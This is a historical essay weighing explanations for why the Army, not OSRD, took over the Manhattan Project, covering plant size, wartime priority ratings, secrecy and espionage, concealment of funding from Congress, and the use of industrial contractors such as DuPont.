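Bush probably set up OSRD's Planning Board to prepare for production, not to build the full-size plants. The Department of Energy describes the board's job as making engineering studies, supervising the pilot plants and having plans ready when production began, which fits what Bush was telling the Top Policy Group in the same month. Smyth's list of the board's duties suggests that it was meant to build the plants. If so, OSRD at first intended to build the factories itself, which would weaken the standard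 explanation that they were too large for a research agency.

But the board did more than plan. Murphree's group was responsible for the supply of uranium ore and arranged for chemical companies to turn uranium into the gas that the separation methods needed. OSRD was also hiring engineering firms. In the contract list that Bush sent to Roosevelt in March 1942, companies held 14 of the 26 contracts and about $1.5 million of the $2.6 million. M. W. Kellogg had $50,000 to work on gaseous diffusion with the aim of designing a pilot plant, and Standard Oil had $100,000 to do the same for the centrifuge. The diffusion plant was going to cost 375 times as much as the largest contract, which was for $400,000, but the list shows that OSRD could work with companies as well as universities.

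Legal authority was probably not the obstacle. In October 1941 Roosevelt told Bush not to go beyond research and development without his permission, but he lifted that condition on the project by approving the later plans. Neither Bush's letter of March 1942 nor the report of December 1942 mentions a legal bar to OSRD's building plants. The Army also lacked some of the powers it needed. It had to ask Roosevelt for permission to sign contracts beyond its available funds and to protect contractors against losses, and he could have given Bush the same permission he gave the Army.

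Money is a better explanation, but not a decisive one. At the October meeting Roosevelt had indicated that he could find a way to finance the project. In December 1942 the Military Policy Committee suggested that he either pay for the next stage from funds under his own control or let the Chief of Engineers sign contracts for money the Chief did not yet have. Only the second option depended on the Army. And if Colonel Marshall's story of the $15 million cheque is true, the Army had already given OSRD money without taking over its research. The practical difficulty was that the $315 million still to come was more than twice OSRD's entire annual budget, so it would have been much easier to notice there than in the Army's construction accounts.

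OSRD's main weakness was its lack of staff. It could have hired an engineering firm to design and build each plant, as the Army did. In December 1942 the Army was still looking for firms to engineer the diffusion and electromagnetic processes, and it was close to an agreement with DuPont on the piles. But somebody in the government had to buy the land, supervise several very large contractors at once, and provide power, roads and housing for the workers. The Corps already had an organisation that did this routinely. OSRD would have had to recruit one during the war, while competing with the Army for engineers and while its leaders believed that Germany might be up to a year ahead. It could perhaps have managed this, but probably not as quickly as the Army.

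That made the handover largely Bush's choice, and he seems to have made it early. In his memoir, Groves praises Bush and his colleagues for recognising their organisation's limits and having the courage to admit them, which he thought very few men would have done. Groves benefited from the decision, but his account fits the dates, since Bush was proposing the handover months before anyone told him that OSRD could not cope. Bush did not give his reasons in the March letter, but his later remark to Congress that research and procurement are incompatible suggests that he would not have wanted to run the factories even if OSRD had had the staff.

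The size of the plants explains well why the Army built them, but not why it also took over the laboratories. A university research contract worth a few hundred thousand dollars was no harder for OSRD to manage in May 1943 than it had been a year earlier, and the June 1942 division of work had left those contracts with OSRD. Smyth writes only that by the spring of 1943 the Manhattan District seemed to be in a position to take them over. Bush had wanted to hand over "the whole matter" as early as March 1942, when production plants were still months away, so he must have seen some advantage in Army control besides the Army's ability to build.

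## The case that the project needed military priority for materials

The Corps of Engineers could build the plants only if manufacturers delivered steel, pumps and electrical equipment on time, and in 1942 every war programme needed the same things. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James B. Conant’s Interview*, James Conant told Stephane Groueff in October 1965 that the AAA priority, the highest rank an order could carry in the wartime economy, had been decisive and that nobody could have built the plants without it. He also believed that Colonel Marshall got into trouble in the summer of 1942 because he couldn't get priorities, and that General Styer brought in Groves for that reason.

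Conant had chaired OSRD's uranium committee, so he was well placed to know, but he was cautious about his own memory. He told Groueff that the struggle had been Groves's worry, not his. He knew of very little written about it and hoped Groueff would find a letter from somebody who had protested at the time. The Manhattan District (1947) left a much fuller record, devoting a volume of its history to priorities and copying many of the letters into an appendix. The letters support Conant on how much the ratings mattered, but give less support to the idea that only the Army could have obtained them.

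### How a priority rating worked

In June 1940 Congress let the President put Army and Navy orders ahead of private ones. From January 1942 a civilian agency, the War Production Board (WPB), ran the resulting system under its chairman, Donald Nelson. The Army and Navy Munitions Board, which reported to Roosevelt through Nelson, assigned priority ratings to the contracts of the Army, the Navy, some other government agencies and some foreign governments.

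Officials gave each programme a project rating according to its urgency. The buyer put that rating on each purchase order, often with a certificate countersigned by a government official. The manufacturer had to accept the order and schedule it according to its rating, and could pass the rating on to suppliers of materials for the product. If the project rating would not bring an item in time, the buyer could ask for a higher rating for that order alone. If orders still conflicted, the WPB could send the manufacturer a directive, a written instruction to make or deliver a particular item first, regardless of the ratings.

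The priority ratings that mattered for the bomb project were, from highest to lowest, AAA, AA-1, AA-2X and AA-3. The Manhattan District started with AA-3. The munitions board approved this rating orally around 13 July 1942, and the letters in the appendix show that the District had it in writing on 23 July. The date of 25 July given elsewhere in the history is probably a mistake. Other war construction had a similar rating that year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had barred construction projects from AA-1 and AA-2, which they reserved for programmes such as landing craft, aircraft, rubber and high-octane gasoline.

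The value of an AA-3 rating depended on how many other buyers held higher ones, and that number grew as the war went on. Early in 1943, while negotiating with General Electric for about $5 million worth of equipment, the District learned that more than 80% of the orders at the five plants involved already carried AA-1 ratings. Groves wrote on 7 February that with AA-3 the company could not schedule delivery. If a plant had a year's work on its books and 80% of that work was rated AA-1, an AA-3 order would have to wait more than nine months, and each new AA-1 order would delay it further.

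By then Groves had authority to use AAA, the highest rating, on single orders, and he had to use it for a large part of this one. He thought AA-1, the second highest, would have been enough and would have done less damage to other programmes, but the rules did not yet allow it. On 12 February the Army's supply headquarters let him use AA-1 and AA-2X on single orders too, on the understanding that he would not issue an AAA where an AA-1 would do.

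The project's rating rose to AA-2X on 22 March 1943 and to AA-1 on 1 July 1944. Neither change moved it ahead of other construction projects, because their ratings rose at the same time.

### Groves and Nelson

Groves got authority to use the AAA rating in his first days on the job. According to *Groves takes command*, he asked Nelson, the head of the WPB, for the highest rating, and Nelson refused. Groves then threatened to tell Roosevelt that the project would have to stop because the board would not support it, and Nelson gave in. On 19 September 1942, two days after Groves took charge, Nelson wrote to him that he was "in full accord" with letting the District Engineer assign AAA ratings to items that he could not otherwise get in time. In his interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Colonel Marshall said he thought Groves had written the letter and got Nelson to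 sign it, though Marshall had forgotten how it happened.

The letter confirms the date and the result, but the threat is harder to confirm. The article gives no source for the conversation, and the District's history records only that Groves asked the munitions board for special arrangements. In January 1944 Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, reminded Nelson that Nelson had been "fully convinced" of the project's need for priority in September 1942. Patterson could have written that whether Groves had persuaded Nelson or bullied him.

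The project as a whole stayed at AA-3, so the article also overstates what Groves won when it describes the project as receiving top priority. The formal authority of 26 September covered single items and went to the District Engineer, who was still Marshall. He had to report each use within 24 hours, with supporting facts, and avoid delaying programmes such as landing craft and aircraft without good reason. In October Marshall told his area offices to ask for the lowest rating that would work, and not to request a higher one for a whole engine when they lacked only a bolt.

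In a letter to Bush, apparently from October 1942, Conant wrote that the priority was "not as sweet as we had imagined", because Ferdinand Eberstadt, who had chaired the munitions board, had warned Groves against misusing AAA. Rereading the letter in 1965, Conant wondered what would have counted as misuse. Still, according to the Manhattan District, nobody else in the war was delegated this kind of authority.

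*Groves takes command* describes the threat to go to the President as a bluff, but the plan that Roosevelt approved in June gave Groves some support. It recommended the highest priority for the most promising plants, provided that their detailed designs were far enough along and that they were the plants whose demand for scarce materials would do the least harm to other urgent programmes. The remaining plants would get a rating only after officials had compared their needs with everyone else's. In September the project's leaders had not even settled which methods to build, so Nelson could have replied that it was too early for a top rating. On 26 December 1942, according to Patterson, Roosevelt again directed that the project have the highest priority, which settled any such doubt. Even then, the project's rating stayed at AA-3 for almost three more months.

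### The conflict between priority and secrecy

The District had a reason to accept a modest AA-3 rating, because it made the project look like any other war construction job. A blanket AAA would have made it obvious to every supplier that something unusual was going on. The history presents this as a benefit of the rating, but that may be partly hindsight, since the Joint Chiefs' rule would have kept the project out of AA-1 and AA-2 anyway.

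Secrecy also made it hard to get AAA ratings for single items, because the WPB normally wanted a detailed justification for each one and the District could not explain what the item was for. The two sides agreed to let one Army officer, the head of the District's liaison office in Washington, issue all the District's AAA ratings on his own authority. He stayed in constant contact with the WPB's chief of priorities and reported each rating afterwards. On a certificate for a classified order, the District could write "Special" instead of describing the goods.

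The WPB therefore had to trust the District in a way it did not have to trust other claimants. Conant told Groueff that there were battles over priorities throughout the war, but that in most of them people could argue about cannon against ships, or ships against airplanes. For the bomb, he said, officials had to grant priority "almost entirely on faith".

This worked less well as the project grew and dealt with people who had never heard of it. In January 1944 Patterson complained to Nelson that publicity for landing craft and high-octane gasoline had begun to affect the District's progress, and asked him to tell the WPB that the District came first. During a shortage of natural gas the following winter, the WPB ranked factories to decide whose supply to cut, and the District found several of the project's suppliers ranked too low. The Thordarson Electric Company, a Chicago transformer maker,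 had more than 100 AAA orders from the District, but the WPB division that supervised the company knew nothing about them.

By May 1945 the WPB had stopped hiding the project's rank from its own local committees. Its restricted list of urgent production named the Manhattan District in the top class, ahead of certain aircraft carriers, without indicating what the District made. A local official who wanted to give a factory this rating had to hear from the Army that the District's liaison officer had recommended it. The District could probably have used this method earlier, because an official can put a project first without knowing its purpose. But many more people would have learned the District's name, and in 1942 the project's leaders were trying to avoid any attention.

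### What AAA could and could not do

Between October 1942 and March 1946 the District's AAA certificates came to more than $77 million. That is about 3.5% of the $2.2 billion the District spent, but the total includes wages, land and running costs, so AAA's share of equipment spending must have been higher. From October 1944 to February 1945 the District accounted for $9 million (41%) of the $22 million in AAA ratings that the history lists for all users, while the rest of the Army had $5 million. The small sums aren't a strong objection to Conant's case for priority, because a missing pump can hold up a plant that is otherwise finished, and the District was supposed to save AAA for items like that.

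A stronger objection is that AAA ratings sometimes failed. At Thordarson, the District's contractors and area officers each insisted that their own job was the most important in the war. With so many orders at the highest rating, the company could not use the ratings to decide which to fill first. In April 1944, nearly $10 million of Allis-Chalmers' work on blowers and electrical equipment for the diffusion plant received AAA ratings, but the company still fell behind. In August the WPB issued a directive to move about 300 machinists from the company's main plant to the one making the blowers.

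The District relied on such directives more than any other user in the war and received several thousand. One, from January 1945, required a manufacturer to send the District an industrial truck it had planned to build for a paper company, which was to get its truck a month later.

This hurt other agencies, as Conant had suspected. Scientists and contractors knew they were working on the top job in the country and someone would find them whatever they needed, so they often ordered at the last minute. Almost all these late orders needed an AAA rating, a directive or some other special help. The WPB and the Army's own production staff complained constantly that this disrupted factories and delayed other programmes. Patterson assured Nelson in 1944 that the project had not seriously interfered with anything important, but he was asking for more priority when he wrote that.

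The District chose not to take the copper it needed from other programmes. The electromagnetic plant required enormous magnet coils, and making them of copper would have seriously reduced other work, particularly shell production. Silver also conducts electricity very well, and the Treasury had a great deal of it. Marshall recalled telephoning an engineer at Stone & Webster, a project contractor, to compare the two metals regardless of cost. He then sent Captain Allan Johnson, the head of the Washington liaison office, to ask the Treasury for silver.

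The first estimate was about 6,000 tons of silver. Additions to the plant raised it to about 14,700 tons, worth some $250 million. The Under Secretary of the Treasury approved the loan after the War Department promised to guard the silver. According to Marshall, a plant in New Jersey drew it into long strips, and Allis-Chalmers wound them onto the magnets near Milwaukee. Borrowers did not have to be the Army, since a few other war plants had also borrowed very small amounts of silver. But the Treasury probably would not have lent this much to an agency that could not guard it.

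The District also avoided the queue for new equipment by looking for used equipment. Early in 1944 the laboratory at Los Alamos wanted seventy machine tools almost immediately, but manufacturers quoted four to six months. The liaison office heard that the government was cancelling airplane contracts at a Brewster Aeronautical plant on Long Island. It put an officer in the plant to stop anyone else from removing the tools, kept Army trucks waiting outside, and negotiated with the Navy and other claimants until it had all seventy. Over the whole project, the District acquired about 4,000 used tools and 5,000 new ones.

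### Whether the priority had to come from the Army

The main evidence against the claim that the project needed the Army to get priority comes from the summer of 1942. The Army took charge of procurement in June, but three months later the project still had only the ordinary rating for construction. Some of the resistance came from inside the Army. Marshall recalled asking for materials from Lucius Clay, an old friend who worked under General Somervell. Clay said he needed them for ration tins, among other things, and did not think the bomb would work. He said Marshall would get them only over his dead body, "or words to that effect". Marshall suggested taking the matter to Somervell, and he remembered that he and his colleagues eventually got Clay overruled. Marshall's position in the Army let him appeal Clay's refusal, but it did not give him priority.

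The low rating may also have done less harm that summer than Conant remembered. *Groves takes command* blames some of the delay on Marshall's failure to get steel and other critical materials. But the District could usefully have ordered only a limited amount, because it had not bought the Tennessee site and did not know which plants it would build.

OSRD could probably have obtained ratings too, since the munitions board rated the contracts of civilian agencies, although the history doesn't list which ones. A rating also didn't depend on who managed the work. The District's contractors did most of its buying themselves and used its ratings, much as companies with rated defence orders can today. A company building a plant under an OSRD contract could have used AAA in the same way if the board had given OSRD the authority.

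The board might not have done so. The Army and Navy controlled it and were competing for the same materials, so OSRD would have been asking its rivals to let it go first. OSRD would have needed Roosevelt's help. Conant said that the President ultimately controlled the priorities, and he thought only the President could have weighed the bomb against the rest of the war. He pointed out that the committee of May 1942 had recommended an all-out effort only if the urgency justified one, which only Roosevelt could decide. Bush dealt with Roosevelt directly about the bomb, while the colonel had been in the job for two days. If Bush had threatened to tell the President that the project was finished, Nelson would have had at least as much reason to believe him as to believe the colonel.

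The Army did have advantages once it had the authority. At one time or another, seventeen of the District's area offices had staff working on priorities. When valves ran short in 1944, the District stationed a man at the Duriron Company's plant in Dayton, Ohio, to help with scheduling, materials, labour and draft deferments, and he stayed until July 1945. Nearly all the project's construction equipment, more than 12,000 pieces at one point, came by transfer from the Corps of Engineers and other builders of war plants. Patterson also argued for the District. Conant guessed that Patterson had many doubts about a project he knew little about. Patterson may well have had them in 1942, but by 1944 he was writing to other agencies to demand that they put the project first.

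The rules also favoured plants that the government owned. From June 1943 the District could rate machine tools and other capital equipment bought for the government without asking the WPB. Equipment that a contractor would own needed the WPB's approval if one certificate totalled more than $500. This was a practical reason to have companies run government plants instead of building their own, although the owner did not have to be the Army.

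The evidence suggests that the project needed the President's backing and a senior person willing to use it aggressively. Roosevelt had given his backing in June 1942, but it did little for the project's priority ratings until Groves arrived. The Army then made that backing much easier to turn into deliveries. I think Conant's words fit this account better than the stronger claim that only the Army could have supplied the plants, since he was explaining why Groves succeeded where Marshall had not.

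The timing also limits how much the need for priority can explain. Bush was proposing a handover months before the District had any priority rating. He may have foreseen the competition for materials, but the dispute over ratings explains the choice of Groves better than it explains the decision to bring in the Army. It explains even less about the Army's takeover of research contracts in 1943, because laboratories could get supplies under a separate WPB order, and a university did not need to work for the Army to use it.

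## The case that secrecy required Army control

Secrecy may explain why the Army took over the laboratories as well as the factories, which neither the size of the plants nor the competition for materials explains. According to the security chapter of the Army's official history, reprinted in the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the project's leaders believed in early 1942 that the Army was best prepared to enforce "a foolproof system of security". This was an important factor in their decision to hand the project over. If the Germans learned of the American work, they might speed up their own or send spies and saboteurs. The leaders also wanted the first use of the bomb to be a complete surprise. The Atomic Archive also gives the need for security as a reason for placing the project inside one of the armed services. An armed service had its own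 guards and investigators, and a budget large enough to hide the project from most of Congress.

The letters of March 1942 give this view less support. Bush did not mention secrecy when he proposed the handover on 9 March. Roosevelt raised it two days later in *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* (1942), agreeing to the handover on condition that Bush was certain the War Department had made adequate provision for "absolute secrecy". He probably would not have asked Bush to check this if they had already agreed that better security was the reason for the move. But he did want exceptional secrecy for the bomb, and wrote in *Roosevelt's letter to Groves* (1943) that the project had to be "even more drastically guarded" than other highly secret war work.

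### OSRD's security arrangements

Physicists began restricting information about fission before any agency did. In 1939 refugee scientists tried to persuade their American colleagues to withhold papers on fission, and from April 1940 a committee of the National Research Council persuaded most of them to do so. The NDRC took over the uranium work that June and adopted security rules that matched the Army's and Navy's. Its sections had to classify sensitive material, obtain clearances for all employees and practise compartmentalization, telling each person only what the job required. OSRD kept these rules and added others on personnel, documents and plant security.

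Bush then shut most of his organisation out of the uranium work. According to Smyth, the NDRC's members agreed on 28 November 1941 to give it up. Conant recalled in his interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the members had no clearance for the work and knew nothing about it. His deputy on the committee, Edward Moreland, shared an office with him towards the end of the project and never knew that Conant had anything to do with a bomb.

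OSRD dropped the word "uranium" from the section's name. In its notes from December 1941, the committee called plutonium "copper" and uranium-235 "magnesium", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-1 Committee* (2017). The contract list that Bush sent to Roosevelt described Columbia University's work as preparing "certain pure chemical substances by physical means".

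Clearances were less strict in practice than on paper. In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton because he had signed petitions it considered too radical, and Bush overrode the refusal. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, Bush reasoned that the press had already speculated too much about fission for anyone to keep the subject as secret as he would have liked. He therefore thought it safer to bring a doubtful scientist into the project, under an oath and observation, than to leave him outside. If a bomb came close, Bush thought, it might be wise to do this with "practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject, but OSRD had no means of watching that many people.

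### Lansdale's visit to Berkeley

That same month, Conant asked the War Department for help because the project's leading scientists feared that Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley was careless. The Army sent him John Lansdale, a Cleveland lawyer serving as a captain in military intelligence. According to his memoir, *Military Service* (1987), Lansdale put on civilian clothes, took a room on campus and said he was doing some research before volunteering for the war.

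On his first full day Lansdale walked through two open gates marked "No Visitors" to the site of a new cyclotron. He found blueprints lying on a bench, and the construction superintendent told him that the scientists were after a "new explosive". A man he had seen in Lawrence's office told him that a pound of uranium-235 held enough energy to lift every building in San Francisco half a mile into the air. Of all the people he met, only the laboratory's administrator showed any reluctance to talk. Lansdale's report alarmed Conant, who sent him back in uniform to read passages from his diary to the staff.

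Lansdale reported to Conant days before Bush wrote to Roosevelt. If Conant told Bush about Berkeley, that would help explain why Bush wanted to hand over the research as well as the construction. This is a guess based on the dates, since Bush's letter does not mention the visit.

At Berkeley, OSRD had rules but nobody to enforce them. Under a wartime agreement, the FBI was responsible for investigating subversion in any work that the Army and Navy did not supervise. Until September 1942, that included the uranium laboratories, but according to Lansdale, nobody had told the FBI about the project. OSRD could have asked the FBI for investigators. Lansdale thought the FBI seldom did surveillance well, though he regarded it as a rival. The Army could also help without taking over the project, as it had just shown at Berkeley.

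### What the Army added

The Army did not have a foolproof security system ready in 1942. Its regulations limited an engineer district to routine local security, according to the National Counterintelligence Center, and the section Colonel Marshall set up that summer was much like those in other districts. In late September Groves asked Lansdale to run the project's security. Lansdale chose an officer in each of the Army's regional commands to report directly to him, bypassing the commanding general, and soon had several hundred officers and agents. Two counterintelligence officers formed an Intelligence Section inside the District in February 1943. More agents followed at Oak Ridge, Chicago, St. Louis, Los Alamos and Berkeley, according to the U.S. Army's *CIC Detachment Organized for Manhattan Project, December 18, 1943*.

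At the end of 1943 the War Department reorganised its counterintelligence work in the United States and told Lansdale's office to stop keeping central files on individuals. Groves and Lansdale avoided this restriction by forming a detachment inside the District on 18 December, with 25 officers and 137 enlisted men. It later grew to 148 officers and 161 men, and the District eventually had eleven branch intelligence offices. The Army created this dedicated security force more than seven months after it took over OSRD's research contracts, and partly to avoid its own normal procedures.

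The Army also had powers over places and people that OSRD lacked. According to Wellerstein, Los Alamos was isolated because the project's leaders thought secrets would leak too easily from universities. Barbed wire separated its laboratories from its houses, and from late 1943 the Army regularly censored the mail there. Military police helped guard the Tennessee site. Conant recalled that he and Tolman were the only scientists who could visit every site. Agents served as almost constant bodyguards for Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Compton and the physicist Enrico Fermi. The Army's counterintelligence chief on the West Coast suggested that Oppenheimer's guards also keep a check on him.

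OSRD had applied compartmentalization mainly to research, and the Army extended it to almost everything. The District divided up plant blueprints so that no one could tell what the whole plant was for. It told manufacturers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and it told plant managers to split raw material orders among several suppliers. Workers at the electromagnetic plant received a plausible but false explanation of what they were making.

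Groves could also remove suspects from the project without a trial. Lansdale explains that a trial would have exposed more secrets. The Army drafted some suspects and sent them to isolated posts, which was hard on anyone it suspected wrongly. Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, describes the suspicions about Rossi Lomanitz, one of Oppenheimer's students, as fairly ungrounded, yet Groves removed his draft deferment and had him sent to the Pacific. OSRD could have pressed a laboratory to dismiss a scientist, but it could not have controlled where he went afterward.

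### Hiding the money from Congress

The project's leaders feared Congress as well as the Germans. Wellerstein points out that the Germans probably couldn't have stopped the project even if they had known about it, while members of Congress could have cut its funds or forced a public debate. In December 1942 Bush wanted Roosevelt to ask Congress for most of the money early in 1943. Instead, the project drew on the Army's appropriation for engineer services, and the project's leaders put off fully briefing anyone in Congress until they needed at least $600 million for fiscal year 1945. On 18 February 1944 Stimson, Bush and General Marshall briefed the Speaker of the House and the House majority and minority leaders. Stimson and Bush briefed four senators in June. Both groups of legislators promised to get the money approved without revealing its purpose.

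Rumours reached other members anyway. In February 1945 Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the House Appropriations Committee, wrote to Stimson that Conant had reportedly sold Roosevelt on "breaking down the atom". He had also heard that a barrel of the product would keep Berlin burning for a year, which he thought far-fetched. He threatened to oppose the funds and make the rumours public. Stimson and another committee member talked him out of it by promising him a visit to some of the project's sites. In May, Engel and four colleagues spent two days at Oak Ridge.

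The strongest argument for Army control is that OSRD could not have hidden $600 million among its own contracts. But while the project needed the War Department's budget to hide the spending, it did not necessarily need the department's management.

### Objections to compartmentalization

After the war the physicist Leo Szilard told a congressional committee that the country could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He said compartmentalization had kept scientists from realising that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs, because "the two two's were in a different compartment". If he was right, most of the delay probably came before the Army arrived, so his example is better evidence against compartmentalization than against the Army. Compton's committee was already estimating the cost of separating enough uranium-235 in November 1941, after more than a year of work under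 the NDRC's rules.

Other complaints do concern the Army's rules. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, decided after a month at Los Alamos that he would be more useful at his old company. He compared working under the rules to doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed in detail on what information Chicago and Los Alamos could share and named the people who could share it. They barred any exchange about production piles, weapons or timetables. To discuss the most sensitive subjects, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person. Tolman, Groves's adviser, worried that the rules might be too strict, and within weeks Oppenheimer was also worried about poor contact between the laboratories.

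Groves believed that compartmentalization saved time by making people "stick to their knitting". James Franck, a physicist who had disliked the policy, conceded in September 1945 that the officers had needed to be unrelenting, but he thought the policy had wasted talent and time. There was no second bomb project with open discussion to compare against, so any estimate of the months lost is a guess. According to *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg 1995), Groves understood that the scientists' work was crucial but saw it as one of many critical parts of the project. He may therefore have found some laboratory delay acceptable as long as the plants were not ready.

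### Leaks and spies

According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the new industrial contracts, large plants and tens of thousands of workers needed to get a bomb sooner "also tended to weaken security". The Manhattan District's own history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), records more than 1,500 leaks, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage.

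Most of the leaks seem to have come from carelessness. Agents investigated several Southern clergymen who had preached about uranium-235 in 1943, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. More investigators find more leaks, so the total does not mean that the Army was worse at keeping secrets than OSRD had been.

Soviet espionage is a better test of whether secrecy required Army control. In October 1942, when Berkeley was still working under OSRD contracts, a Communist Party official told a member who worked at the Radiation Laboratory to keep his job so he could learn about its secret work. The FBI and Army agents discovered the leak by February 1943 and soon identified the people involved, but within about a year another Berkeley scientist was passing on information about piles. At Chicago, a Soviet agent had already obtained considerable technical information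 when the FBI learned of him in April 1944.

The most damaging espionage took place at Los Alamos, the most closed of the laboratories. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant there, helped steal classified data. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team, learned much of what he later told the Soviet Union about the bomb. The National Counterintelligence Center dates his first delivery to June 1945. The project's counterintelligence agents did not learn of the spying at Los Alamos until late that summer, after the war ended.

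Fences and mail censorship did little against people who were supposed to be inside, and Greenglass spied despite being under military discipline. OSRD had no investigators, so it would probably have missed both men too. The Army's system was not foolproof, but it may still have been better than OSRD's. The Military Policy Committee reported in early 1944 that it had discovered no Axis espionage, but the Germans may not have been looking very hard, since Lansdale writes that they turned out to be doing very little on atomic energy.

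Groves also took risks when he thought the bomb required them. In July 1943 he ordered a clearance for Oppenheimer because he considered him "absolutely essential to the project", even though a security officer had just reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. Bush had made much the same judgement about Compton.

### Hiding the project and protecting its details

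Over the course of the war, officials came to interpret Roosevelt's "absolute secrecy" as a requirement to hide the fact that a secret project existed at all, according to Wellerstein. Protecting technical details is a different job. (It is the relevant one for theft of AI models, since developers advertise that their models exist.)

OSRD could probably have protected the details if the FBI or the Army had supplied the enforcement it lacked. Its contractors did other secret weapons work on university campuses, and the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) quotes OSRD's official historian, Baxter, boasting that "secrecy was maintained without a Gestapo". Army agents were already investigating Berkeley before the research contracts changed hands. Taking over the contracts let Groves set the laboratories' rules himself instead of working through Bush, which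 was convenient but not essential.

OSRD was better than the Army at hiding the project when making small purchases, as the few contracts it placed for the District after the transfer suggest. But it could not have passed off the plants as ordinary research, whereas the Army could make them look like ordinary war construction. The project's modest priority rating helped with that disguise.

Even then, the Army needed civilians to keep the plants out of the newspapers. In February 1943 Bush proposed adding atomic energy to the subjects the press had voluntarily agreed not to discuss. Groves and the head of Army intelligence feared this would do more harm than good, until an official at the civilian Office of Censorship persuaded them otherwise. On 28 June that office asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium and a list of related subjects.

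In 1946 Congress moved atomic energy from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and kept the wartime project's rigid controls on information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. Civilians could therefore be responsible for atomic secrets, but the commission had control of the whole enterprise and a statute behind its rules, and OSRD had neither in 1942.

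## The case that contracting never reached a limit

One view is that contracting, OSRD's way of working, never reached a limit. Bush arranged for the Army to build the plants before OSRD had tried to build one, and the Army then hired companies and universities to do nearly all the work. The explanations based on size, priority and secrecy all assume instead that the project was transferred because there was something OSRD could not do.

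### How Bush steered the decision

In 1941 Bush had the National Academy of Sciences review the uranium programme three times. According to Gosling, the first report, in May, disappointed him because it gave no evidence that the research would pay off in a war that might come soon. The reviewers did not expect a bomb before 1945. Bush changed the committee and asked for an engineer's view, but the July report offered no prospect of immediate applications either. Days later he and Conant received a draft of the British report, which estimated that the critical mass was about ten kilograms and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Bush then ordered a third review, this time telling Compton to answer technical questions about critical mass and destructive power, partly to check the British results. He went to see Roosevelt on 9 October without waiting for the reply.

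The title of historian Stanley Goldberg's 1992 article on Bush and the decision to build the bomb, *Inventing a Climate of Opinion*, implies that Bush created the agreement that a bomb was worth building rather than merely passing the scientists' advice on to the President. The three reviews partly support this. Bush chose when to ask and what to ask, and he personally took the answers to Roosevelt. But he does not seem to have wanted a particular answer from the start, and the British calculations probably did more to change the outcome than his new instructions.

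Bush also controlled when the Army came in. In October 1941 he got Roosevelt's permission to explore construction with the Army. OSRD had not yet built a pilot plant, and it had not tried and failed to build a full-size one. Jones's Army history covers the Top Policy Group under the heading "Preparing for Army Take Over", in the chapter before the one on the Manhattan District. According to the Department of Energy's *Vannevar Bush*, he "carefully managed the transition" in the summer and autumn of 1942.

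Bush and Conant kept a good deal of influence after the transfer. The Department of Energy compares the new organisation to a large corporation, with the Military Policy Committee, which Bush chaired, as its board of directors and Groves as the vice president for operations. Bush also remained one of the main channels to Roosevelt, took a leading part in the talks with the British, and started the first discussions of how to control atomic energy after the war. Conant helped to staff the Army's new laboratory at Los Alamos. When the head of a physics group at Princeton complained that Oppenheimer had taken his best people, Conant said that from then on he would approach department heads and laboratory directors before Oppenheimer approached their staff.

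None of this shows that OSRD could have carried on by itself. Bush planned the handover early, so OSRD did not lose the project by trying to build the plants and failing. But he may have planned it because he expected OSRD to fail at construction, or at least to be slow.

The handover also went beyond OSRD's usual practice of giving a finished weapon to the services. OSRD kept its contract for the MIT radar laboratory throughout the war, while the Army and Navy ordered radar sets from manufacturers. If Bush had followed that pattern with the bomb, the Army would have taken the factories and left him the laboratories at Chicago and Berkeley.

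### The Army's contractors

The evidence is better for the other half of the case, that the Army itself relied on contracts. Larry Owens, in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (1994), describes OSRD's strategy as centralising the management of research in Washington while leaving private contractors to perform it. That description also fits the Manhattan District well, since the government owned the main plants and the Los Alamos laboratory but companies and universities ran them.

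| Plant or laboratory | Who designed and built it | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic plant, Oak Ridge | Stone & Webster | Tennessee Eastman |
| Gaseous-diffusion plant, Oak Ridge | M. W. Kellogg (design) and J. A. Jones (construction) | Union Carbide |
| Pilot plutonium plant, Oak Ridge | DuPont | University of Chicago |
| Plutonium plant, Hanford, Washington | DuPont | DuPont |
| Bomb laboratory, Los Alamos | Construction firms under Army engineers | University of California |

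The main industrial contracts were cost-plus-fixed-fee. The government paid whatever the work cost, plus a fee agreed in advance. Because the fee did not rise with the costs, a company could not earn more by running up the bill. It also did not lose money if the plant failed. A fixed price would have been impractical because nobody could say what a plant would cost before its designers knew how the process worked.

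The companies hired and managed their own staff. Groves recruited the firms himself, often by appealing to their executives' patriotism, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Big Science* (2014). Kenneth Nichols, who succeeded Colonel Marshall as District Engineer, had secured the first deals with Stone & Webster and DuPont, according to the introduction to the museum's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview*.

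Stone & Webster did reach a limit. The Army had initially given it the plutonium engineering on top of its other work, and by the autumn of 1942 it had more than it could handle, much of it far outside its field. In his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *It had taken them many years to get nylon into mass production* (2025), Groves recalls deciding that only DuPont could handle all three phases of the plutonium work: design, construction and operation. Compton agreed at once and said it would be a great relief. Groves thus looked for another contractor and did not consider having the Army do the work itself.

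### DuPont's contract

DuPont joined the project without knowing its purpose. In August and September 1942 it lent chemical engineers to the University of Chicago for work the Army described only as being of great military importance. It agreed in a letter contract of 3 October to help design a pilot plant for recovering an unnamed product. The company learned about plutonium only in November, according to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, which sets out the scope of the later contract.

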